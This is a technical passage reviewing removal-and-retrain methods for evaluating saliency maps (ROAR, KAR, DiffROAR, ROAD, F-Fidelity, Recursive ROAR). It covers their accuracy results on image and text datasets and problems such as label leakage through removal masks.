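| VarGrad with Integrated Gradients | 25.25% | 25.15% | 16.43% |

All three base methods did worse than the random order and the edge filter. On Birdsnap, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest was only about six percentage points less accurate than one trained on complete images. Without retraining, accuracy fell steeply for all three methods, which made them appear to work well.

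Hooker and colleagues describe the base methods as worse than random at every fraction of pixels removed, but their figures contain a few exceptions. Guided Backprop narrowly beat the random order on all three datasets when they removed 10% of the pixels. SmoothGrad with Guided Backprop did so at both 10% and 30%.

Plain SmoothGrad mostly did not improve on the base methods, although it takes 15 times as much computation. With Integrated Gradients, it made the result worse on every dataset when 90% of pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better than a random ranking of pixels with every base method. VarGrad with the gradient gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, 10.41%, and VarGrad with Guided Backprop gave the lowest on Birdsnap, 5.20%.

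Squaring the scores before averaging them makes so much difference partly because it removes the sign, so a strongly negative score ranks as high as a strongly positive one. Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring the scores without the noisy copies. All three base methods then did slightly better than random, and Guided Backprop improved by 8.43 points when 90% of the pixels were removed. The researchers concluded that the size of a score may be a better guide to a pixel's importance than its sign.

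Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. In the example images, these two methods removed whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues left the reason to future work. Two of the reviewers suspected that the test favours coarse maps and asked for an experiment with Grad-CAM. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) later found a bias towards blurry masks in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*.

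### Negative scores that stay in the picture

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) repeated ROAR on three smaller datasets. They also found that the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did worse than random when they removed 90% of the pixels. They attribute much of this to the signs of the scores. Removing pixels from the most positive score downwards leaves those with the most negative scores, which can contain a lot of information about the label.

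As a simplified example, suppose every handwritten 1 and 7 contains the same upright stroke, so the stroke can't distinguish the two digits. The stroke gets a positive score in the map of a 1, so the tester removes it. It gets a negative score in the map of a 7, because it is stronger evidence for a 1, so the tester leaves it in. Now only the 7s have the stroke, and a new network can use it to separate the two digits perfectly. If both digits are equally common, the mutual information between the stroke and the digit has risen from 0 bits to 1 bit. Cai and colleagues derive a more general version of this result for features that several classes share.

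The map in this example was correct, because the stroke did count against a 7. It got a bad score because of the order in which the tester removed the pixels.

Because of the softmax, a pixel can also get a negative value when it raises the score for the class. If a pixel raises the score for "7" a little and the scores for other digits a lot, the probability of "7" falls. A map of the probability then gives that pixel a negative value, although a map of the score would give it a positive one.

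Ranking by absolute value avoids the problem. In one comparison by Cai and colleagues, it lowered accuracy to about 6 points below that of random removal.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, Keep And Retrain (KAR), which keeps only the top-ranked pixels and replaces all the others. A good ranking should leave accuracy high. They judged KAR poor at distinguishing methods because the results were so close together. On Food-101, the accuracy of networks retrained on only the top 10% of pixels ranged from 67.08% to 83.30%, depending on the method. When they removed the top 90% instead, accuracy ranged from 8.34% to 83.14%.

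Cai and colleagues dispute this verdict, arguing that the wide range in ROAR comes from comparing signed rankings with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which are unsigned. The Food-101 figures support their argument, because the range among the six signed estimators alone is nearly the same under both methods, at about 14 points under ROAR and 12 under KAR.

When Cai and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels on their own datasets, Integrated Gradients ranked first every time. The table compares it with random removal. The network receives 10% of the pixels in all three columns.

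| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | Highest-ranked 10% (KAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.62% | 97.02% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.34% | 79.54% | 83.86% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.19% | 60.66% | 71.99% |

Cai and colleagues trust the KAR results more partly because the results match theory, which they think predicts that Integrated Gradients will beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad will beat the gradient. This argument is somewhat circular. Researchers run these tests to find out whether methods with attractive theories describe real networks well, so agreement with those theories can't validate a test.

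KAR and ROAR can also contradict each other. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so Hooker and colleagues' results for Food-101 can be set out as a comparison between the two ends of each ranking:

| Ranking | Accuracy with top 10% | Accuracy with bottom 10% | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.13% | 68.37% | −0.24 |
| Gradient | 78.82% | 78.36% | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.35% | 80.87% | 1.48 |
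| SmoothGrad with gradient | 83.30% | 83.14% | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with gradient | 73.05% | 8.34% | 64.71 |
| VarGrad with gradient | 74.24% | 15.69% | 58.55 |

SmoothGrad had the best KAR result of any estimator and the worst ROAR result. Removing pixels from either end of its ranking left the retrained network almost as accurate as one trained on complete images, which reached 84.54%. This fits the explanation by Cai and colleagues, since the two ends of a signed ranking contain pixels with large positive or negative scores. It would also fit another explanation, that the network can infer the label from the shape of the gaps.

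SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are much better than SmoothGrad at separating informative pixels from uninformative ones, even though their highest-scoring tenth of pixels is less useful than SmoothGrad's. Those pixels probably lie close together on the object, so a network that sees only them sees a small part of it, whereas scattered pixels give a rough impression of the whole object.

### Fine-tuning as a cheaper alternative

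Cai and colleagues also replaced full retraining with fine-tuning, as Hesse and colleagues did for single deletions. In the fastest version, they kept the top-ranked pixels and adjusted only the network's final layer, which turns its internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training rounds, this was about 100 times faster than training a new network.

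Retraining only the final layer also keeps the model closer to the original. The layers that extract features from the image don't change, so the network can't learn to recognise evidence that those layers don't detect. However, the distribution shift partly returns, because the frozen layers weren't trained on images with pixels removed. On CIFAR-10, keeping the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest gave 83.86% accuracy with full retraining and 31.57% with only the final layer retrained. Keeping a random tenth gave 63.34% and 19.12% respectively.

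On ImageNet, the version that needs less computation produced a result that the theory did not predict. For a ResNet-50, methods that use a reference image generally did better than those without one. For a Swin transformer, Integrated Gradients did almost the same as a random order, whether Cai and colleagues kept its top-ranked pixels or removed them. They suggest that the network's output may stay flat along much of the path from the reference image to the real one, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel out along it. Averaging over noisy paths restored much of the performance.

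### DiffROAR: subtracting the bottom from the top

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison between the two ends of a ranking into a test of its own. They wanted to check a common assumption about the gradient, namely that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. ROAR, they argue, can't test this by itself because it looks at only one end of the ranking. Their test, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that show only the top-ranked k% of pixels and another on images that show only the bottom-ranked k%. The score for a ranking A is

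DiffROAR(A, k) = P(top k% of A) − P(bottom k% of A)

where P is the best accuracy that a network of a given design can reach when it sees only those pixels. In practice, Shah and colleagues estimate P by training networks and measuring their accuracy on test images altered in the same way. If the top tenth of the pixels gives 70% accuracy and the bottom tenth gives 55%, the score is 15 percentage points. A negative score means that the pixels at the bottom of the ranking are more useful than those at the top.

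A random ranking scores zero on average, because its top tenth and bottom tenth are both random tenths of the image. Hooker and colleagues' random ranking came close on Food-101, with a difference of −0.24 points. Every ranking scores zero at k = 100%, where both networks see complete images.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, so the problem that Cai and colleagues describe doesn't arise. They tested fractions from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs. They used simple networks with two hidden layers for SVHN (small pictures of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They used ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad groups.

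They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the changed image. The trained network is harder to fool with such changes, but it is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

| Dataset | Score of standard networks | Score of adversarially trained networks |
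|---|---|---|
| SVHN | positive | positive and much higher |
| Fashion MNIST | close to zero for most k | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | negative for k below about 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | negative for k below about 40% | positive |

With 10% of the pixels visible on SVHN, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network. Training against larger changes raised the scores further on all four datasets. Results were similar for three other network designs. With 20% of the pixels visible, their standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and their adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

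The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are surprising because they mean that a new network predicted the label better from the pixels with the *smallest* gradients than from those with the largest. Hooker and colleagues had found that squared gradients, which rank pixels in the same order as absolute gradients, did slightly better than random under ROAR. The datasets differ, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because both ends of a ranking can be less informative than a random selection of pixels. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels before retraining, so it doesn't test how informative they are on their own.

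Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros and when they changed the retraining settings. But when they skipped retraining, the simple networks passed the test whether or not they had been trained adversarially, so the result for the gradient depended on whether they retrained.

The difference between standard and adversarially trained networks is hard to interpret because adversarial training could raise the score in two ways. It may produce gradients that describe a network's behaviour more faithfully, or it may make the network rely on different features that are also useful to a newly trained network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR can't distinguish between these explanations unless we know which features a network uses, and they built artificial images, called BlockMNIST, to investigate.

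### Assumptions behind every retraining test

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example of how researchers use ROAR today. On CIFAR-10, removing half of the pixels according to its new method lowered the accuracy of retrained networks to about 30%, further than any rival did. The paper concludes that the method most accurately identifies the features essential to "the model's decision-making process". To get from the accuracy of a new network to the decisions of an old one, a reader has to accept several assumptions:

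- The new network learns the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues call this the key assumption of both ROAR and DiffROAR. They cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but here the two networks also have different training data, and the tester has deliberately taken away what the original may have relied on.
- The remaining pixels don't duplicate the missing ones. Shah and colleagues give the extreme case of a dataset whose features are all positive for one label and all negative for the other. Any single feature reveals the label, so every ranking gets the same score.
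- The positions of the gaps don't reveal the label. Retraining lets a network learn that grey means nothing, but it also lets the network learn from where the grey is.
- Removing the same number of pixels is a fair comparison between rankings. As with the blurred basketball clips, scattered gaps may do less damage than a solid block of the same size.
- The order of removal fits the meaning of the scores. Someone who removes pixels from the most positive score downwards treats strongly negative pixels as the least important, although the network may rely on them heavily.
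- Training gets close to the best accuracy that the altered images allow. Hooker and colleagues tuned the training settings for each dataset and then used the same ones for every altered version. A network that needed different settings to cope with 90% grey would make the missing pixels seem more important than they were.
- A result for the whole dataset applies to the map at hand. ROAR produces one accuracy figure for thousands of maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that retraining tests don't directly assess the explanation of a specific input. A doctor with one X-ray and one heatmap learns only how the method did on average.

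## Class information in the shape of the removed region

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right side of a picture. A good saliency map highlights the object, so a tester who runs ROAR covers the object with a grey patch. A newly trained network can still answer correctly every time from the position of the patch. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good map a very bad score.

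*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain class information leakage. The removal mask records which pixels the tester removed, and its shape can reveal the label whatever the remaining pixels contain.

When the tester keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, leakage can raise the scores of bad maps. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that leads the tester to remove pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. The map explains nothing, but it gets the best possible score because a retrained network can classify each picture by where pixels are missing. Leakage could therefore explain why SmoothGrad had both the best KAR result and the worst ROAR result on Food-101.

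### Separating the pixels from the mask

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to analyse the problem, because it limits how accurate any classifier can be. With two equally common classes and half a bit of information about the label, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and about 89%. More information almost always means higher accuracy.

Write C for the label, M for the mask and x′ for the image after the tester has filled the gaps. The image and the mask together contain a certain amount of information about the label, and there are two ways to count it. One can start with the mask and add whatever the image contributes beyond it, which gives I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M). Or one can start with the image and add whatever the mask contributes, which gives I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′). The totals must be equal, so

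I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The outcome determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The feature information is what the filled-in image adds about the label once the mask is known, and Rong and colleagues think a test should measure this quantity. The mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the label. The mitigator is what the mask would still add once the filled-in image is known. If the fill hides the mask well, the mitigator is large and cancels the mask information.

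In the left-or-right example, the label carries 1 bit of information, and the mask reveals all of it. The table compares a grey fill with a perfect repair, which continues the background so that nobody can find the gap.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Perfect repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

A fixed fill value makes the mitigator zero in general. If one colour always marks a removed pixel, anyone can reconstruct the mask exactly from the image, so the remaining uncertainty about the mask, H(M | x′), is 0. The information that the mask adds about the label can't exceed this uncertainty, so the mitigator is also 0. The retrained network then benefits from all the class information in the mask.

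The feature information can differ from the evidence left in the pixels. Suppose each picture also had a caption stating its label. Removing the object would leave the caption in place, but the feature information would still be 0 because the mask had already revealed the label. The identity shows how leakage distorts a score, but subtracting the mask information wouldn't necessarily correct it.

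### Recognising images from their masks

To find out how much class information real masks contain, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, which are black-and-white patterns of removed and remaining pixels. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each by itself and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network classified almost 80% of images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network that received the full images.

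They also checked whether a network can find the mask in an image with a fixed fill. A small network with three convolutional layers classified each pixel as original or replaced and made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

Even a good map can produce an informative mask. If a map accurately traces a horse, removing those pixels leaves a horse-shaped gap, which a network can learn to recognise. The experiment also shows only that a retrained network *could* use the mask, because the network receives the remaining pixels too and may rely on those. But one set of accuracies suggests that the masks mattered. When Rong and colleagues removed the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and retrained, accuracy was 74.94% with the top 10% removed and 74.95% with the top 50% removed. A network that depended mainly on the remaining pixels would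 probably have got worse.

### Maps that encode the prediction

Some attribution methods produce masks that reveal the class because of the way they learn. L2X, for example, trains two networks together. A selector chooses a few pixels from each image, and a predictor guesses the label from those pixels. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) let L2X choose a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

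One pixel can't contain that much evidence, but the selector receives the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and choose a different pixel position for each digit. The predictor can then learn which position goes with which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that methods of this kind need at most one pixel per image if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes. They point out that a network retrained for ROAR can learn such a code.

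Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate predictor trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. These random masks have no relation to the label, so EVAL-X can't learn the code. It was right 11.4% of the time when given L2X's single pixels, which is close to guessing. Their own attribution method, REAL-X, trains its selector with a predictor of this kind. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X.

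Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A map encodes the label if knowing which features it selected gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. In their example, a map for a pneumonia model highlights the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but which one the map highlights reveals the diagnosis.

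A less contrived case has three features, a, b and c, each decided by a fair coin. The label equals a with 90% probability if c is 1, and equals b with 90% probability if c is 0. A map selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never selects c itself. Someone who knows only the value of a can guess the label with 70% accuracy, because the label depends on a only half the time. Someone who also knows that the map selected a can infer that c is 1, which raises the accuracy to 90%.

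Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this map the best possible score. Once the tester removes the relevant feature, the other two contain no information about the label, so a retrained network can do no better than chance. ROAR can't show that the map left out c, though the score seems fair because the map did find the right feature. EVAL-X does better in principle, because no encoding map can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score. But if a map may select only one feature, EVAL-X still scores the encoding map higher than one that always selects c.

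Puli and colleagues therefore propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every map that doesn't encode above every map that does. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for film reviews. But the guarantee is stricter than most users would want. A map that selects the same useless corner pixel in every image encodes nothing, so it must rank above an otherwise excellent map that encodes slightly.

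Training the evaluator on random masks does not prevent another kind of leak. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines maps that depend on the class being explained, such as those from SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. If a tester computes the map for the correct label, evidence against that label gets a low score, and a test that keeps only the top features removes it. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% risk of returning to hospital, and the notes say that the patient "denies chest pain". Without the word "denies", the risk might appear to be 80%. The top features can then predict the label better than the complete input does. Computing the map for the model's own prediction prevents this on average, but it can still make that prediction look more certain than it is.

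### ROAD: hiding the gaps

Rong and colleagues try to stop the leak by making the removed pixels hard to detect. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

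When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their values depend on each other, so a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the weighted mean of their neighbours. They call this noisy linear imputation. The small network that had easily found pixels filled with a fixed value made far more mistakes when finding pixels filled this way.

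A generative network hid the gaps even better, but it sometimes added false details, such as new markings on a dog, and it worked poorly when most of the image was missing. It also needed training and tuning for each dataset.

Rong and colleagues tested whether the new fill made evaluations more consistent by ranking the eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways and computing the rank correlations.

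| Rankings compared | Fixed fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings any more, so Rong and colleagues left it out of ROAD. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

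The fill also changed which methods did well. When Rong and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first and retrained, the new fill moved SmoothGrad from last to first among the four versions of Integrated Gradients. VarGrad, which had done well in the experiments by Hooker and colleagues, came last with the new fill.

The networks can behave differently even when the order is the same. The next table shows accuracy after removing the top half of the pixels, as ranked by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad.

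| Fill | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 74.95% | 14.67% |
| Noisy linear imputation | 67.52% | 45.63% |

The new fill reduced the gap from 60 points to 22, but the original network still performed poorly on the altered images, so ROAD reduces the distribution shift without removing it. ROAD also turns a large hole into a smooth patch that a network may recognise, and Song and colleagues found that it is still biased towards blurry masks.

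The results on Food-101 were weaker. With retraining, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF rose from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, as in ROAD, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change their ranking. The rankings with and without retraining still correlated at 0.81 for both removal orders.

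Consistency is also an imperfect goal, because two tests can agree when they share a bias. They can also disagree for good reasons. For example, a map that is good at finding irrelevant pixels but bad at ordering the relevant ones should do better under LeRF than under MoRF. Rong and colleagues make the same point and say that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning once on random masks

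Another way to prevent leakage is to let the network get used to gaps that have nothing to do with any saliency map. Hase and colleagues did this for text and Hesse and colleagues for single image patches. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, turn it into a test for images, text and time series:

1. Make a copy of the trained model and fine-tune it on inputs from which a random selection of up to 10% of the features is missing.
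2. Compute a saliency map for each test input and take the s highest-ranked features.
3. Remove a random half of those s features, or 10% of the whole input if that is less.
4. Record whether the fine-tuned copy still gives the right answer, and repeat steps 3 and 4 fifty times with different random selections.
5. Subtract the average accuracy from the copy's accuracy on intact inputs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the features outside the top s.

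As in other removal tests, the drop should be large for the top features and small for the rest. Each time, the tester removes half of the pixels under test, up to a limit of 100 in an image with 1,000 pixels. The tester therefore removes 50 pixels at a time when testing the map's top 100, and 100 rather than 200 when testing the top 400.

The limit keeps the number of missing pixels within the range that the copy learned to handle. Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. It classified 73.23% of intact images correctly, but only 41.81% of images missing a random tenth of their pixels. The fine-tuned copy classified 73.10% and 72.97% correctly.

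However, the pattern of missing pixels can still differ from the patterns used in fine-tuning, where the gaps were spread over the whole image. If the top 400 pixels form a single blob, a quarter of the blob disappears while the rest of the image stays intact.

F-Fidelity requires fine-tuning only once, however many attribution methods the tester compares. For two methods on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378. Each further method would add about 550 seconds to F-Fidelity and about 3,700 to ROAR.

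Zheng and colleagues also address the choice of s. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that if the map ranks features correctly, the drop in accuracy grows until s reaches the number of most important features and shrinks once s is large enough. In tests with coloured digits that filled 10% to 25% of the image, they could estimate the digit's size roughly from the curve.

### Checking the tests with deliberately damaged maps

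To evaluate tests of saliency maps, Zheng and colleagues took a map from an established method and made six versions of it, with noise levels from 0 to 1. They assumed that more noise makes a map less faithful, ranked the versions accordingly, and compared this ranking with the one that each test produced.

The table shows the rank correlation between the noise level and the effect of removing top-ranked pixels. The effect should shrink as the noise grows, so −1 is a perfect result and 1 means the order is exactly reversed. "Plain removal" uses the original network without retraining. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, removes a random part of the top features, as F-Fidelity does, but without the fine-tuning.

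| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other tests everywhere, but it was far from perfect for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. With LayerCAM, a related method, F-Fidelity's correlation on the same dataset was only −0.26, while ROAR's was 0.98. When Zheng and colleagues removed low-ranked pixels instead, all four tests put the maps in the right order on both datasets, so F-Fidelity has an advantage on images only when the top-ranked pixels are removed.

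Leakage may partly explain why ROAR ranked the noisiest Grad-CAM maps highest. A clean map produces a compact gap whose shape and position can reveal the label, and noise makes both less informative. But removal without retraining also ranked the maps wrongly on CIFAR-100, even though the network had no chance to learn from the gaps. Scattered black pixels probably disrupt a network trained on intact images more than one compact gap does, which makes a noisy map look better.

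On text, the simple test worked about as well as F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues say this is because their language models lost little accuracy when words were missing. One classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences fell only from 82.45% to 79.82% when they removed a random tenth of the words. They recommend the simple test for models this robust.

The experiment assumes that noise always makes a map worse. This should be true on average for a map that is better than a random order, because noise moves the ranking towards a random one. But noise would improve a map that is worse than random, and a test that scored the noisy version higher would be right. Hooker and colleagues found several methods that did worse than random under ROAR. The perfect results with low-ranked pixels make it unlikely that the Grad-CAM maps were that bad, but those results come from the same kind of removal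 test that the experiment is supposed to check.

Noise also breaks a map's compact regions into scattered pixels, so a test that only rewarded compactness could rank all six versions correctly without measuring faithfulness. It would be more informative to damage a map while keeping its texture, for example by shifting it sideways or mixing it with a map from another image.

### Language models that expect missing words

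In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) prepared for removal tests while fine-tuning the model that people will use for the task. They chose RoBERTa, a language model that learned by guessing hidden words and so already had a placeholder for them. During fine-tuning, they left half of the texts in each batch intact. In each of the other texts, they replaced a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, with the placeholder.

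On intact texts, the resulting models did as well as normally fine-tuned ones across 16 datasets. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs were unstable on two artificial reasoning tasks. The benefit was clearest when every word was hidden, because an ordinary fine-tuned model did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the new models did not.

Because the top-ranked words aren't a random selection, Madsen and colleagues also checked whether texts with those words masked were still in-distribution for the model. They recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked texts, then used a statistical test to look for unusual activations on texts masked according to a saliency map. With their fine-tuning, they found almost none. They acknowledge that this can't prove the texts are in-distribution, but few other removal tests include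 such a check.

The test hides the top-ranked words, recomputes the map for the remaining text, and repeats until no words are left. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for a random order. On film-review sentences, the plain gradient scored 12.2% and Integrated Gradients with signed attributions scored 31.8%. Hiding one word at a time and ranking the words by their effect scored 51.6%. The best score, 56.4%, came from a search for the order of removal that lowers performance fastest.

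That search directly optimises the quantity that the test measures, so its success was predictable. Hiding single words has a similar advantage, because it uses the same operation as the test. Madsen and colleagues argue that such methods are more faithful here, since the model has learned to handle hidden words. Their argument is plausible, but it would be more convincing if a different kind of test gave the same result.

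### Whether it is still the same model

F-Fidelity evaluates the original model's map by querying a fine-tuned copy. If the copy relies on different features than the original, a faithful map can get a bad score, as it can under ROAR. The risk is smaller with F-Fidelity because the copy starts from the original's weights and never trains on images that had their best evidence removed using a map.

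Zheng and colleagues measured how often the copy and the original gave the same answer. Agreement on intact images was high, but it fell as they hid more pixels during fine-tuning. The copies that worked best with missing pixels were therefore the least like the original, so they recommend hiding 10% as a compromise. Even at that level, accuracy can change by more than three percentage points. A vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 50.25% to 46.91%, and that of a network that detects boiler faults rose from 82.22% to 86.39%.

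They also show that Grad-CAM produces similar-looking maps for the original network and the copy. That is weak evidence, because two networks can use the same region of an image in different ways. Agreement between their answers is also inconclusive, since a network can give the same answer after learning to use other features. Training on images with random gaps may well make this more likely, because a model that relies on several features is less affected when one is missing.

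Madsen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by deploying the fine-tuned model, but an auditor judging a model already in use can't do this. ROAD helps here because it queries the original network, although its images remain somewhat unfamiliar to that network.

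## Whether a retraining score measures the model or the data

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one the saliency map explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. According to the 2020 paper *GANMEX*, removing features without retraining measures a particular network, while ROAR is more an indication of whether an attribution method finds the dataset's key features.

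### Two features that do the same job

A correct map can get a bad score because the retrained network uses other evidence, as with the timestamp in the X-ray example. In the simplest case, given by Zhou and colleagues, two features, x₁ and x₂, predict the label equally well, but the original network uses only x₁ and the retrained one uses x₂.

Suppose a dataset has ten features. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are exact copies of the label, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and the other eight are noise. The table compares the correct map with a map that wrongly ranks x₂ first. A good map should give low accuracy in the first two rows and high accuracy in the third.

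| Test | Accuracy with correct map | Accuracy with wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top feature, no retraining | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the top feature and retrain (ROAR) | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only the top feature and retrain (KAR) | 100% | 100% |

Only the test without retraining tells the maps apart. KAR no longer rejects the correct map, but it accepts the wrong one as well.

Removing more features doesn't help much. The correct map gives every feature except x₁ a score of zero, so the position of x₂ among the other nine is arbitrary. On average, the tester has to remove six features to eliminate both copies of the label, only slightly fewer than the 7.3 needed with a random order. A map that ranks x₁ and x₂ first needs only two removals and gets the best possible score, even though the network ignores x₂.

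Cai and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a model has learned and what the data contain. On their reading, ROAR tests whether an attribution method finds *all* the features relevant to the task, but a trained network may not use them all. Ranking by absolute value doesn't solve this, because a feature that the network ignores scores near zero with or without its sign. Their test that needs the least computation, which retrains only the final layer, should do better, because keeping only x₂ would leave accuracy at chance if the frozen layers ignore it.

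Models retrained on a random tenth of each image's pixels could still recognise most ImageNet objects, so many sets of pixels can probably replace one another, even though real features are rarely exact copies.

### Recomputing the map after each removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, try to solve the redundancy problem with a version of ROAR for text called Recursive ROAR:

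1. Train a model and compute a saliency map for every text.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of words with a placeholder.
3. Train a new model on the altered texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute new maps from the new model, hide another 10% of the words, and repeat until none are left.

Suppose a reviewer calls a film great and later writes that they liked it. If the first model relies on "great", ordinary ROAR may leave "liked" in place for several rounds. In Recursive ROAR, the second model is trained without "great" and has to rely on "liked", so a faithful map of that model highlights "liked" and the tester removes it. In the ten-feature example, accuracy would reach chance after two removals instead of six.

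Recomputing the maps made a large difference on some texts. One task was to detect diabetes from health records that averaged about 2,200 words and were very repetitive. Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word, here with an attention layer. For both models, recursive ROAR showed that gradient maps were better than a random order, which ordinary ROAR couldn't show.

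They condensed each result into one number, the area between the performance curves for random removal and for the map, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of 100% would mean that performance fell at once to its level with every word hidden, and 0% that the map did no better than a random order. The table shows five of the eight datasets. (They did not test attention as a map for RoBERTa, because there is no single way to combine its many attention heads.)

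| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| Long film reviews | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| Film-review sentences | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| Inference between sentences | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
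| Artificial stories | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

No method was best in every case. On the inference task, Integrated Gradients did worse than a random order for the LSTM but best for RoBERTa. It also requires about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, which Madsen and colleagues conclude is rarely worthwhile.

They interpret a score no better than random as evidence that a map is unfaithful, whereas under ordinary ROAR it would be inconclusive. That interpretation seems too strong, for two reasons. The first is that removing 10% of the words at a time can still leave duplicates behind. When they removed words one at a time from the diabetes records, RoBERTa's performance with Integrated Gradients fell to 55% after 10 words, whereas removing about 51 words in one step had only lowered it to 65%. But removing one word at a time requires so many training runs that they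 stopped after 10 words.

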